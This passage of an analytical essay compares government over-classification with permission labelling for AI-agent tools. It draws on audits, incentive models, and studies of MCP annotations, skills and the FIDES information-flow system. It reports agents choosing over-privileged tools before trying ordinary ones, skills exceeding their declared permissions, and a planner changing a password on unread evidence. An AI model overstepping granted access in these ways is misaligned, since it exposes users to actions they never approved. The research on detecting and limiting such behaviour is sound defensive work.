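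Derivative classification widens this gap. If an inspector checks a document against a guide that is too cautious, an over-classified document will pass. A senior Defense official told Congress in 2004 that perhaps 50 percent of the department's information was over-classified. She was estimating from experience, not from a sample, and she included information marked one level too high. The inspectors used a narrower definition, which partly explains why the oversight office's figure was 3 percent. Blind grading of unmarked copies would be a better test here too, if the graders also had to say whether the information needed protection at all.

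In a smaller audit, the Justice Department's inspectors did not find widespread misclassification in their sample, but several documents identified unclassified information as classified. Courthouse News reports that the sample had 141 documents and 357 marking errors, or about two and a half per document. The Environmental Protection Agency had made only eight original classification decisions since 2002. The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Finds Classification Program at EPA Full of Errors* reports that inspectors there reviewed two originally classified documents and found that parts of one needed different levels. Two documents are too few to estimate an error rate, but those inspectors did check whether the levels were correct.

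### Newer audits of guides and markings

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification* (2022) reviewed 50 classification guides, 43 of them from a statistical sample drawn from a population of 1,501. Officials could not find three of the 50, and four more were no longer needed but had not been properly cancelled. For 38 of the remaining 43, officials had not checked for conflicts with other guides on similar information. For 34, they had not identified the classification level of information, and for 23, they had not identified the reasons for classifying it. The audit projected that all 1,501 guides had at least one type of error.

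Many of these are also errors of form, and a guide that omits its reasons may still give the right levels. A missing level is more serious because the person using the guide then has to guess. The department's 2013 interviews suggest how people choose. More than 60 percent of the derivative classifiers questioned had seen similar information classified at different levels, and most of them had used the higher one. The problem extended beyond Defense. CIGIE (2019), a council of federal inspectors general, compared reports by 13 of its members and found recurring problems with the accuracy and completeness of guides in 2013 and 2016.

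In January 2026 the DoD Inspector General reported the results of the Defense Department's own checks of documents marked as Controlled Unclassified Information. Nine percent of more than 48,000 documents from 2023 lacked the block required on the first page, as did 11 percent of 26,000 from 2024. These rates are much lower than 65 or 70 percent, but they cover one kind of error, and the department's components were checking themselves. The inspectors also found that staff who did fill in the block often defaulted to limiting distribution to federal employees, or to employees and contractors, when they could have set no limit.

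Paragraph markings also still cause problems. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reported on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to send information about planned air strikes. The report's only recommendation was that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, review its procedures to make sure staff mark the classified portions of documents properly.

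### Marking software, and models that judge documents

Software can prevent many errors of form. In its 2009 report, the oversight office recommended electronic tools that force the writer to fill in every required marking. But a badly configured tool can cause many errors of judgement. The 2013 Defense evaluation attributed some of the problems with emails to tools that filled in a default classification, which people accepted without thinking. The department planned to require tools that had no default and made users choose a classification. At Homeland Security, the 59 faulty documents came from obsolete marking software.

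A form is not enough to decide how sensitive a document is. The State Department has tried declassifying old diplomatic cables with a machine learning model trained on its human reviewers' past decisions. Such a model can agree with the reviewers on nearly every cable and still fail to protect the sensitive ones. Suppose reviewers would release 980 of 1,000 cables and withhold 20. A program that released everything would agree with them 98 percent of the time, but it would release all 20 cables they wanted to protect. The useful figures are how many of those 20 the model withholds and how many of the other 980 it withholds by mistake.

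Agreement is also measured against the reviewers' labels, which may be wrong. If the reviewers were too cautious about some subject, the model will learn to be too cautious as well and still score well. A company that trains a model on its existing labels will have the same problem, so it should have people relabel a sample from scratch before treating the old labels as correct.

### Three people and a model label 120 tools

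Tools need labels too, and Yan (2026) ran a test similar to the one missing from the government record. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled every tool by what it could do (read, create, modify, delete, send, spend and so on, with more than one answer allowed), what kind of sensitive data it handled, and whether its effects reached beyond the user's own environment.

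The three labellers agreed closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.88 for actions and 0.89 for the other two questions. People probably agree more easily on whether a tool deletes things than on whether a disclosure would do "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage, though nobody has tested the two side by side. The labellers saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, so if a tool is described as archiving files but deletes them, all three would give it the same wrong label.

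Yan then gave the same information to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. After using 20 of the tools to refine its instructions, Yan tested it on the other 100. It matched the people's main action for 90.0 percent of them and their full set of actions for 69.0 percent. It also matched them on data sensitivity for 77.8 percent and on outside effects for 86.9 percent. On all 120 tools, Yan compared the model with three simpler methods:

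| Method | Main action matched | Full set of actions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| Looking for action words | 78.3% | 43.3% |
| Broad read, write or admin scope | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| Copying the most similar tool's labels | 45.8% | 43.3% |

The results in the model's row are slightly too favorable because they include the 20 practice tools, but the model's lead over the other methods is large enough that this hardly matters.

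Yan simulated how these errors would affect a rule that forbids a certain kind of action. With the model's labels, the rule allowed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. Suppose a company has 200 tools, of which 20 can delete data, and forbids its agents to delete anything. At those rates, about three deletion tools would stay available and about seven harmless tools would be blocked. Staff would soon notice the blocked tools and complain, but they might not notice the available deletion tools until an agent used one.

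Sending the model's uncertain answers to a person reduced misses from 14 to 11 percent, while needless interruptions rose from 4 to 7 percent. The improvement was small because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The model was also inconsistent on hard cases. When Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. Yan's software reuses the first answer, so users would never see this variation, and a wrong first answer would stay in force.

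Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The test also used ordinary descriptions, and someone trying to get a tool past the model could write a misleading one. However, Yan deliberately chose tools that were hard to label, so the model might make fewer errors on a typical company's list.

### How errors add up within one label

The model did worse on full sets than on main actions because a full set requires several correct decisions at once. If a label takes n decisions, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the whole label is right with probability pⁿ. Some illustrative figures:

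| Decisions in a label | Whole label right, if each decision is 95% reliable | Whole label right, if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

The invented office has four compartments, so each document needs four yes-or-no decisions. At 95 percent reliability, about 185 of its 1,000 documents would get at least one compartment wrong. Only the 200 Restricted documents belong in a compartment, and about ten of them would lose the one they need, which risks a leak. The other 175 or so would only gain compartments they don't need, which shuts out agents that ought to be able to read them. Because most of the errors are of this second kind, the total number of wrong labels is a poor measure of the risk of leaks.

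The formula assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, but mistakes tend to cluster. A vague document or a badly described tool can cause several at once, and Yan's repeated runs varied only on the difficult tools. Clustering leaves more labels entirely correct, because the same number of mistakes falls on fewer items. With four decisions that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, the share of entirely correct labels ranges from 80 percent, if no item has more than one mistake, to 95 percent, if mistakes always fall together. With ten decisions, the range is 50 to 95 percent.

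A mistake in a shared guide can also put the wrong label on many documents. If the office's guide puts severance agreements under Legal and leaves out HR, every severance agreement will have the same wrong label. A second employee who checks the labels against the same guide won't catch the mistake. Two runs of the same model can produce matching wrong labels for a similar reason. Shared errors are at least easy to fix once somebody finds them, because the corrected entry in the guide shows which documents to relabel.

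### Correct labels that carry too little information

A company that sorts its tools into read, write and admin makes only one choice for each, so it will often choose correctly. But "write" is a correct label for a tool that adds a calendar entry, one that emails a customer and one that empties a folder, so no rule based on that label can allow the first and forbid the third. In Yan's comparison, the broad scopes matched a tool's main action about three-quarters of the time but matched its full set of actions only one time in six.

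A level can also be correct without telling files apart. For example, a payroll file and a client contract can both be correctly labeled Restricted. A scheme that gave every file the same label would never be wrong, but it wouldn't distinguish between any of them.

A detailed label that contains a mistake can be more useful than a vague label that is correct. Suppose a tool can read, modify and delete files, but the model lists only reading and modifying. The label is wrong under strict scoring, and a rule against deleting files would fail to block the tool. But a rule against modifying files would still block it, and a rule against spending money would correctly allow it. A company comparing two labelling schemes should therefore write down the rules it wants to enforce and count how many items those rules would wrongly allow or block under each scheme.

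## Incentives to label too high or too low

Even when the rules are clear and labellers are careful, labels can be consistently too high or too low, because the person who chooses a label rarely suffers from both kinds of mistake. An official may lose her job for leaving a sensitive memo unmarked, but she loses almost nothing by marking a harmless one Secret. A company that makes tools for agents has the opposite incentive, because a warning on a tool may drive customers away, while a missing warning mostly harms other people.

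### Why officials mark too much

Goitein and Shapiro (2011) give the fullest account of the official's incentives in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Drawing on half a century of official reviews and on conversations with current and former officials, they concluded that almost every pressure on an official who classifies information favors secrecy.

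Some of the pressure to label too high comes from status. Codewords conferred status at the CIA, and ordinary markings can do the same for a document and its author. One general told an expert on secrecy that he read only what was marked Top Secret, so anyone who wanted his attention had a reason to use that marking. Agencies also use high labels to keep secrets from one another. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it.

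Secrecy can also hide mistakes and make a policy easier to pursue. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to mark as Secret any document about experiments on humans that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The current order bans classifying information to hide wrongdoing or embarrassment, but the ban depends on the classifier's intent, and she can nearly always name some security reason as well. When the FBI was wiretapping Martin Luther King, an official marked a memo Top Secret to reduce the chance that a reader would leak it to him. J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, then decided that the Attorney General did not need a copy.

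Most over-classification probably has more ordinary causes. In 1956 a Defense Department committee observed that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely did so for protecting too much. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted to classifying nearly all their papers on pending decisions because they didn't have time to check each one. Marking a document takes a few clicks, and even an official making an original classification decision doesn't have to write down what damage she expects from disclosure.

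No one has measured how much each cause contributes, and insiders disagree. A Reagan administration security official attributed as much as 90 percent of classification to protecting bureaucratic turf. Erwin Griswold, who as Solicitor General had argued for suppressing the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment.

Officials have very little incentive to avoid over-classifying. Agencies can suspend or remove an official who over-classifies, even through negligence, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that a classifier had ever lost a job or classification authority for it. Outsiders can't enforce the rule that officials should leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, because the order, reprinted in *Government Control of Technical Information*, specifies that the rule creates no rights that a court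 can review.

### Markings left in place as decoys

In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office audited records that agencies had withdrawn from the public shelves of the National Archives. Some were Cold War documents that had drawn press coverage because they looked so harmless. J. William Leonard, the office's director, reported that many of these were documents nobody in the government considered classified. Agencies had let them appear classified to conceal other, more sensitive material. Presumably, if only the sensitive records had disappeared, researchers could have told from the gaps where to look.

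The decoys misled insiders too. Officials answering freedom of information requests, and even members of Leonard's own audit team, could not tell which marked records contained real secrets. Software couldn't tell either, because it would have only the label to rely on. A company that wants to hide which of its files matter can restrict who may list them instead of putting false labels on harmless ones.

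The same audit shows that some labels would be wrong even without bad motives. When trained reviewers with current guides decided whether a record should stay classified, they were clearly right only 64 percent of the time. The other decisions were either wrong or doubtful, which leaves plenty of room for incentives to influence the choice.

### How much caution is worth its cost

Officials who mark heavily have a serious defence. An agency can remove an unnecessary marking later, but it can't recall a secret once an adversary has read it, so an official who is unsure should choose the heavier marking.

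The argument justifies secrecy where the chance of harm is small but the harm would be grave. It doesn't establish how small a chance is enough, and it assumes that someone will later remove the marking. Needless secrecy can also do permanent harm, for example if the one analyst who would have recognized a threat never sees the report. The intelligence agencies' own leadership has moved away from avoiding risk regardless of the consequences. In March 2017 the Director of National Intelligence's office told agencies to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm when classifying, as the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported.

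A small model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose an item is truly sensitive with probability p. Let H be what the labeller loses by marking a sensitive item too low, and C what she loses by marking a harmless item too high. A low mark costs her pH on average and a high mark costs (1 − p)C, so she does better with the high mark whenever

p > C / (H + C).

The costs here are illustrative:

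| Whose costs | Sensitive item marked too low (H) | Harmless item marked too high (C) | Marks high when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official's own | 100 | 1 | about 1% |
| The government's and the public's | 100 | 20 | about 17% |
| A tool vendor's own | 1 | 20 | about 95% |

Suppose 1,000 documents each have a 5 percent chance of being sensitive. If the official marks them all, about 950 of the markings are needless, and her loss is 950. If she marks none, about 50 sensitive documents go unmarked and her loss is 5,000, so she marks them all. For the government and the public, however, the loss is 19,000 if she marks them all and 5,000 if she marks none. Even an honest and diligent official could therefore make the choice that nearly quadruples everyone else's loss.

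The argument for caution assumes a larger H, the harm from disclosure. If H is 2,000 instead of 100, the right threshold for the government also falls to about 1 percent. An official who marks anything with a 1 percent chance of being sensitive may therefore be right to do so for the design of a nuclear weapon but far too cautious with a travel schedule.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. An agency can raise the official's threshold to 17 percent by setting her penalty for a needless marking at 20, or by reducing her blame for a leak from 100 to 5.

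### When the labeller pays for caution

Officials mark information too low when secrecy hinders their own work. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, reported that people often under-classified documents to make them easier to carry between meeting sites, which the report called "a well-known practice" (quoted in Washington Times, 2004). Imagery from Predator drones went unclassified, and troops protected it with improvised rules. Leonard agreed with much of the criticism but distinguished sharply between the battlefield and the bureaucracy in Washington. The model would predict this difference, because secrecy immediately hinders a soldier who can't show a picture to the unit beside him but hardly affects an official in an office full of cleared colleagues.

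Tool vendors have incentives like the soldier's. In the table, the vendor loses 20 when it puts a warning on a harmless tool but only 1, in blame, when a tool without a warning does damage, so it warns only if it is about 95 percent sure that the tool is dangerous. This threshold assumes that the vendor loses nothing by putting a warning on a dangerous tool. If customers avoid every tool that has a warning, the vendor loses 20 each time it warns and avoids at most 1 in blame, so it never warns.

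### What tool makers declare

The Model Context Protocol lets vendors use annotations to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. It treats a tool without annotations as destructive, and applications are supposed to trust annotations only from servers they trust. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated from source code that about 70 percent of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own, with an uncertainty range of 43 to 88 percent. In 39 of the 41 open-source applications and developer kits they examined for connecting agents to tools, marking a tool as destructive did not change how the software handled it.

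Because an honest warning usually has no effect and a missing one goes unnoticed, a vendor has reason enough to leave warnings out, even with no wish to hide a danger. Two surveys suggest that many vendors give annotations little thought. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools had no annotations. Of the 194 servers offering at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, which looks more like following a habit or a template than deciding about each tool.

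*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools and reaches a similar conclusion about existing annotations. Vendors had marked 52.8 percent of the tools read-only and also filled in the destructive field, which has no meaning for read-only tools. Excluding one large publisher lowers the figure to 26.0 percent. Servers with several tools often used more than one combination of annotations, but at the typical server a single combination covered about four-fifths of the tools, much like the pattern produced by officials who classify by rote.

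Applications could give vendors a reason to annotate by asking for approval before running any tool not marked safe. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 applications and calculated that, under this rule, the share of pairs running without approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. The remaining pairs involve tools that vendors have wrongly marked as safe. Users would also be interrupted more often, as the share of harmless tools in the sample that triggered a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. The 5.4 percent figure may be too low, because it comes from a time when marking a tool safe gained a vendor almost nothing. Once the mark spares customers an interruption, vendors will have a reason to use it more freely.

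Agent skills show a related gap. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads and follows. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. Authors may list the tools a skill uses, but only 12.7 percent of the skills with a readable header listed any. Of those 770 skills, 59 percent could do more than their lists showed. Authors listed tools about twice as often on ClawHub as on skillsmp, but 88 percent of the ClawHub lists understated what the skill could do, compared with 31 percent on skillsmp.

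Those figures don't prove that authors were concealing anything. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes the approval prompts for it, so an author who lists fewer tools leaves more of the prompts that protect the user. The list also can't express access to passwords and other credentials, and the figures rely on a language model's judgment of what each skill could do. But the list is a poor guide for the user whatever the author intended. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) calls this a "consent gap", in which the user approves a skill's description and the agent then acts with everything the skill can reach. A skill that can write files may also change the standing instructions an agent reads in later sessions, when the skill is not in use.

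App stores have used such declarations for longer. Pandey and colleagues note that studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa voice skills all found that developers asked for more permissions than they needed. Those platforms enforced permissions, so an app that asked for too little would stop working, while one that asked for too much still worked. The list in an agent skill restricts nothing, so the skill still works if its author lists too little. Since late 2020, Apple's App Store has shown privacy labels that developers fill in themselves. These labels don't control what data an app can collect, so by the same reasoning we would expect developers to understate what they collect.

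Agent permissions are now labeled both too high and too low. The ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested unnecessary scopes followed the Android pattern of labeling too high, because a service enforces scopes and a missing one breaks a feature. Annotations and skill lists err toward labels that are too low. In both cases the developer avoids problems of their own, and the user is more exposed than she knows. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed actions beyond what the task needed in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about one in ten, so a reviewer who could find those skills would have little reason to restrict the rest.

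### Making classifiers answer for their markings

The current order requires derivative classifiers to identify themselves on what they mark, which first made it possible to trace a bad marking to the person responsible. This has little effect if nobody reviews the markings. In fiscal year 2005 the oversight office visited 18 agencies and found that seven had no self-inspection program and another seven never looked at actual documents. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission had proposed that an ombudsman in each agency sample markings and identify who was making the errors, but the government did not adopt the idea. After the 2006 audit, Leonard asked agencies to consider something similar and to sample their documents routinely.

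Goitein and Shapiro went further, proposing that classifiers write a short explanation of the damage they expected and that each agency's inspector general audit 20 to 30 documents from every classifier selected for review. If more than a quarter of the decisions were wrong or unsupported, follow-up audits could lead to retraining, suspension and eventually loss of the authority to classify. Officials who left information unmarked because the guidance was unclear would not be punished. In the model, the audits raise C and the protection from punishment lowers H.

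It makes sense to judge a classifier on a batch of documents because penalties for single documents would have to be very large. Suppose auditors check one document in a hundred. To raise the average disincentive for a needless marking from 1 to 20, they would have to impose a penalty of 1,900 for each one they found, 19 times the blame for a leak. However, someone who needlessly marks one document in five would normally pass a batch review if they filled in the forms correctly.

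Goitein and Shapiro wanted to start with a trial at one or two agencies, but their idea remained a proposal. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has used part of it, requiring a written justification for each original classification decision and a description of the damage disclosure could cause. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the oversight office called this a best practice, but that endorsement is not a measurement showing that over-classification fell. The requirement also leaves out derivative decisions, which are the great majority.

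Leadership has produced a clearer result at least once. Hazel O'Leary, then Secretary of Energy, was reportedly horrified by her department's old radiation experiments on people. In 1995 she began a review of its classification guides that led to the release of the complete list of American nuclear tests. The government can't easily repeat this by rule, because presidents seldom choose the heads of security agencies for their views on secrecy.

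Anyone cleared to see a document may challenge its classification. In fiscal year 2010 there were 722 formal challenges and nearly 77 million classification decisions. Even if only 10 percent of those decisions were wrong, there was only about one challenge for every 10,000 wrong decisions. Sixteen percent of the challenges succeeded at least in part. Many employees didn't know they had the right to challenge, and those who did might have to take their complaint to the person who had made the decision. Goitein and Shapiro suggested anonymous challenges with prizes of about $50, or $100 for winning on appeal. Under their proposal, the classifier would normally face no penalty when a challenge succeeded, so that colleagues wouldn't resent one another. The proposal would correct more labels after the fact but leave the classifier's incentive almost unchanged.

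### Taking the label away from the vendor

A company can't audit or discipline the makers of every tool it uses, but it can ignore their labels and write its own. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends checking a tool's description against its code before an agent sees it, and disabling or down-ranking tools whose descriptions don't match their code.

Recent tests suggest that this is practical. Yao and colleagues had language models read the source code of sampled tools and decide which were destructive. Two people independently labelled some of the same tools, and the models' labels matched on 51 of the 56 that the two people were sure about. In the other five cases, the models called a reversible or harmless action destructive, which is the safer mistake. A simpler program that searched for telltale verbs and other patterns did much worse, missing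 83 percent of the destructive tools in 40 sets of code that the researchers listed in full. Reading code also catches misleading descriptions, which the labellers in Yan's test could not detect.

An independent labeller still has incentives. If a company gives the job to a security team that is blamed for every leak but never hears about blocked work, it replaces the vendor's 95 percent threshold with the official's 1 percent. The team should also be held responsible for blocking harmless tools. A marketplace that labels the tools it lists has a different problem, because it earns nothing from a tool that its warning drives away.

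### Charging for secrecy and for access

Unlike audits and independent labels, a price on classification doesn't require anyone to judge whether a marking was needed. Lin (2014), in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, argues that officials overuse classification partly because it costs their office nothing. He would charge offices by the word, with higher rates for higher levels. In his example, a document with 450 Secret words at 5 each and 200 Top Secret words at 50 each costs 12,250. Each office would get a classification budget and could keep some or all of what it didn't spend.

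In the model, a price t applies to every high mark, needed or not. The official then marks high when p exceeds (C + t) / (H + C). With her original costs of H = 100 and C = 1, a price of 16 raises the threshold from 1 percent to about 17 percent without anyone checking her decisions. Near the end of the year, however, an office that has spent its budget has a reason to leave sensitive text unmarked. Lin would let such an office move money from elsewhere or earn credit by declassifying old documents. His scheme is also an untested proposal.

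JASON's 2004 report applied a similar idea to reading. It proposed that access depend on the risk of each transaction instead of a fixed level, since showing a document on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy. It measured risk in tokens, each equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. People could trade tokens for different kinds of access. The government kept its levels, but *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), by researchers at IBM and the Defense Department, took up the idea. The researchers objected that JASON had given no method for calculating a token's value.

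Cheng and colleagues define the risk of an access as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. The software allows an access freely below a "soft boundary" and refuses it above a "hard boundary". In between, it may allow the access with extra precautions and charge the risk above the soft boundary to the user's line of risk credit. Suppose the boundaries are 10 and 100. An analyst wants a report whose disclosure would do damage valued at 1,000, and the software estimates a 3 percent chance of a leak through her. The risk is 30, so the software deducts 20 from her credit. With a credit of 100, she could do this five times. Managers would later compare what she had achieved with the credit she had used, and adjust her credit.

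The weakest part of the scheme is its probability estimate, which the researchers acknowledge is a guess. They argue that every access rule contains a guess and that theirs is at least explicit. They built a prototype for System S, an experimental IBM system for analyzing data, which shows that software can run the scheme but not that people take better risks under it. If the damage value comes from existing levels, it would be too high for over-classified documents.

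Cheng and colleagues expected the sum of everyone's credit to cap the organization's total risk, but accesses below the soft boundary use no credit. An agent could read 1,000 documents at a risk of 9 each, for a total expected damage of 9,000, without using any. A budget for agents would have to deduct credit for every access, or at least count the accesses below the boundary.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job, three ordinary and three more powerful. Each ordinary tool failed the first time the agent tried it. Adding an unenforced privilege score from 1 to 10 to every tool's description made agents less likely to use a powerful tool before they had tried all the ordinary ones. In the largest improvement, the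 rate fell from 38.4 to 19.1 percent. Adding irrelevant numbers, such as response times, didn't help.

On most models, the prices mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The agent tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, although a second attempt at an ordinary tool would have worked. Prices did more when the agent was also told to use the least privilege and retry at the same level. On the model with the largest improvement, the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool rose from 18.8 percent to 51.1 percent with both. An agent loses nothing by ignoring a displayed price. Parkinson and colleagues did not test an enforced budget, which would eventually stop an agent that ignored prices.

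In tests on two smaller models, replacing 30 percent of the privilege costs with random numbers left most of the benefit intact. But a vendor's errors would not be random. If agents prefer tools with low privilege costs, every vendor has a reason to declare a low one, and vendors of the most powerful tools have the most to gain. Someone other than the vendor therefore has to set the costs, just as with the labels.

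## Keeping labels accurate as information ages and is combined

An independent labeller with every reason to be honest can still end up with wrong labels, because the right label changes. Information becomes less sensitive over time, but nobody lowers its label. A new document inherits every restriction on its sources, even those that protect information it doesn't contain. Both problems keep information from people and agents that could safely use it. Labels can also protect too little, because documents that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined.

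### Secrets that expire before their labels

American rules set a deadline for declassification to account for information becoming less sensitive with age. Under the current order, classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of the year in which they become 25 years old, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless an agency has an approved reason to keep them secret.

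Relyea recounts that President Reagan's 1982 order dropped earlier arrangements for automatic declassification. President Clinton's 1995 order restored limits on how long information could stay classified, and President George W. Bush then postponed the 25-year deadline from April 2003 to the end of 2006. The oversight office's *Report to the President* (2005) lists what agencies could do with an old record by then: declassify it, exempt it, exclude it, delay it or refer it to another agency with an interest in it.

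Automatic declassification takes a lot of labour because an agency that wants to keep any secret past the deadline has to read its old records to find it. Referrals add more, because a record that draws on several agencies' secrets needs a decision from each of them. By Relyea's figures, spending on declassification fell from $232 million in 2001 to $48.3 million in 2004, and pages declassified fell from 100 million in 2001 to 29 million in 2005. In December 2009 President Obama gave the government four years to deal with a backlog of more than 400 million pages at the National Archives. These pages had already been through automatic declassification, but problems with referrals and quality checks kept them from the public.

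Output later recovered. infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) reports that agencies reviewed 102.2 million pages in fiscal year 2016 and declassified 43.9 million, or 43 percent. The other 57 percent may have held real secrets, or reviewers may have been too cautious.

Appeals offer a little evidence that agencies withhold too much. In fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, an interagency panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 of the documents in full and six in part, and upheld the agencies on seven. People tend to appeal when they expect to win, so these results probably overstate how often agencies are wrong. The panel closed another 44 appeals without a ruling and received 34 new ones, so the queue shrank by about 24, leaving about 1,200 appeals that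 would take about 50 years to clear at that rate.

Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification that year, including 390 on automatic declassification and 539 on freedom of information requests. Assigning more staff to requests makes some sense, because at least one person is interested in a requested record, while many records that reach the deadline may interest no one.

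Records from 2001 reach the deadline at the end of 2026. In May the Public Interest Declassification Board urged agencies to prioritize two sets of 9/11 Commission papers that the commission had wanted released. They are a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence presidents received about al Qaeda in the three years before the attacks, and 17 interview transcripts. *PIDB Executive Session held on September 16, 2026*, a post by brogers on the Board's blog, lists the public release of commission records as a topic of the September meeting. That same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* called the whole declassification system "broken".

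A company can avoid some of this work by setting an expiry date when it assigns a label. A ledger may be Restricted only until the company publishes its quarterly results, and software can lower the label that day without anyone rereading the ledger. A personnel file has no such date, so somebody has to review it. The company can start with the files that its agents most often request but can't open, because outdated labels on those files block the most work.

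### How an agent's label climbs

Label creep is drift in which labels only rise. Agents cause it quickly because they can read many documents in one conversation, and everything they write afterwards gets the join of those documents' labels, which is the highest level and every compartment among them.

In the invented office, 200 of the 1,000 documents are Restricted, with 50 in each of four compartments. Suppose an agent with access to everything reads n documents at random. The chance that it has read at least one Restricted document is about 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the chance that it has read something from a particular compartment is about 1 − 0.95ⁿ. These are the illustrative results:

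| Documents read | At least one Restricted | A particular compartment | Average number of compartments | All four compartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 14% | 0.6 | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 1.6 | 2% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 2.6 | 15% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 3.7 | 72% |

After the agent reads 20 documents, its output is labeled with three or four compartments 55 percent of the time. If most employees are cleared for only one, almost nobody can read that output, perhaps not even the manager who asked for it. This can happen even when the output is a note about travel policy that repeats nothing from the Restricted files.

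Real agents search for relevant documents, so they usually stray less than the table assumes. A narrow grant also limits label creep. An agent cleared for (Restricted, {Finance}) can't read an HR file, so its output can't pick up the HR compartment. The table describes the worst case, an agent with a broad grant and no particular direction. But a search across the whole store can come close to that, since even a few lines from an HR file in the results would add the HR label.

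Out-of-date labels make creep worse. If 100 of the Restricted documents no longer needed that label, lowering them to Internal would cut the chance of reading a Restricted document from 49 to 27 percent after three documents, and from 89 to 65 percent after ten. Starting a new conversation also reduces creep. If the agent divided the 20 documents among four conversations, each would pick up an average of 0.9 compartments instead of 2.6. The benefit disappears if the agent copies its notes from all four into one report.

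### Keeping labelled text out of the planner's view

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), disentangling information from different sources as it flows through a model is an unsolved research problem. FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, treats every document in a conversation as having influenced the answer, but limits what enters the conversation.

When a tool returns something that would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable. The planner, the model that chooses the agent's next step, receives only the variable's name. It can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the real text and checks its label before running the call. For example, an agent can send a user's latest three emails to a colleague without the planner reading any of them.

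If the user wants a summary instead, a second model with no tools can read the emails and write one. The summary goes into a new variable with the emails' labels, so the conversation's own label doesn't change. Sometimes the planner needs to learn something from the emails, such as whether one asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no and record that restriction in the label, and a policy may then let the planner see the answer. One such answer can hardly contain an attacker's instruction and reveals little of a secret, but many can reveal a lot, since 20 are enough to pick out one item from a million. As a last resort, the planner can open the variable and accept its label.

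Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent:

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

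With the checks on, no attack really succeeded against either planner, compared with 152 against the ordinary planner without them. The checks lowered the ordinary planner's average completion rate across the four settings from 84 to 42 percent. FIDES raised it to 50, so hiding text recovered about a fifth of the loss. FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner in travel because most travel tools were allowed to act on untrusted text, so hiding it brought little benefit, and because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary planner doubled to 16 points. Today's models would probably handle variables even better.

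These results apply only indirectly to the invented office, because in the tests FIDES hid text because it was untrusted, never because it was secret. It could hide an HR file in the same way, but the tests don't show how many tasks an agent would then complete.

Hiding text can also lead to worse decisions. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were stored in variables. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening the variables. The benchmark counted this as a success, but in a real account the description might have shown that the payment was the rent.

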